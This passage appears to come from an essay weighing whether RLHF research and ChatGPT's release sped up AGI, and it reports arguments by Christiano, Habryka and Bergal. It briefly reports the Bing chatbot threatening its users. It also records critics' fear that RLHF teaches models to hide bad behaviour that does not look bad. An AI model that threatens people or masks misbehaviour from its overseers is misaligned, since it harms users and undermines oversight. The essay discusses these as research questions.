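Christiano thought ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with users and made it much easier to try, and because the public had not noticed how good the models had become. He expected that training on well-written sample conversations, without RLHF, would have had a very similar effect. He had seen comparisons of two OpenAI models, one trained with full RLHF and one without, that suggested full RLHF brought a real but modest improvement.

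A few weeks later Microsoft released the Bing chatbot, which threatened its users. Habryka treated it as a natural experiment, because another user had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF and it was much less fit to sell than ChatGPT. Christiano thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly, since it repeated itself in ways that other models without RLHF did not. The evidence for both views is weak because neither man knew how Microsoft had trained the chatbot.

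Habryka's and Christiano's numerical estimates were closer than one would expect from their argument. Habryka put total AI investment at $200–500 billion a year, so his $10 billion was an increase of 2–5%. Christiano was probably happy to accept that. He estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought AGI forward by one to four weeks, while Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI. Christiano's wild guess was that his own work on RLHF and language models had brought it forward by a few days.

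In the worked example, losing a week at the end loses about 190 person-years of work, because 10,000 people are working by then. Losing sixteen weeks would lose about 3,100, more than the 2,800 that the whole early field contributed directly. But if the same event also brings the surge forward by 16 weeks, the lost time comes from the years before the surge, when only 400 people were working, and the loss is about 120 person-years. Christiano made this point in a footnote, saying that people did so little work on AI risk each week in 2018 that having a ChatGPT-like awakening a week sooner was not a major loss and might even have helped.

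Christiano's other defence was that somebody was going to develop RLHF sooner or later. One commenter replied that in that case the work must have been neutral, since developers would have done it without any interest in alignment. Habryka complained that people had defended RLHF research to him by saying that it would probably not happen without them. Christiano answered that nearly everything in science would happen eventually, and that doing it sooner and differently is what matters. That is consistent, but it applies to harms too. If RLHF research gave safety researchers a useful head start, it probably also gave one to companies selling chatbots.

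Christiano found a different objection more compelling. He had wanted RLHF mainly as a basis for more ambitious methods, such as having AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge. Most of these methods did not work well on the models of the time, and he had misjudged the size of model they needed by about a factor of 100. He conceded that one could have "just waited until people would do it anyway" and meanwhile worked on things that succeed with smaller models. Ord had warned about this nearsightedness in 2014, and Christiano showed it despite being otherwise unusually good at anticipating what companies would need.

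Some critics also feared that RLHF hides problems, because it trains a model to avoid behaviour that looks bad to people, and some bad behaviour looks fine. Christiano replied that without RLHF, developers would use other quick fixes, and that it was unreasonably optimistic to expect superficial problems to force anyone to develop deep solutions. He was defending RLHF by doubting claim F, which the surge view also depends on.

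A commenter on Bergal's post argued that if early recruiting efforts get credit for the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, then those efforts have probably done more harm than good. Bergal disagreed, arguing that anyone who counts the companies should also count the wider movement concerned with catastrophe, without which the world would face the same dangers with less awareness of them. Habryka agreed that benefits should be counted as broadly as costs, but still found it quite plausible that the net effect was negative.

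Neither side of that argument can accept claim G as it stands. If the early field helped create the companies that employ many of today's safety researchers, those researchers' later effort did not come unprompted, whether or not the companies have made the world better off.
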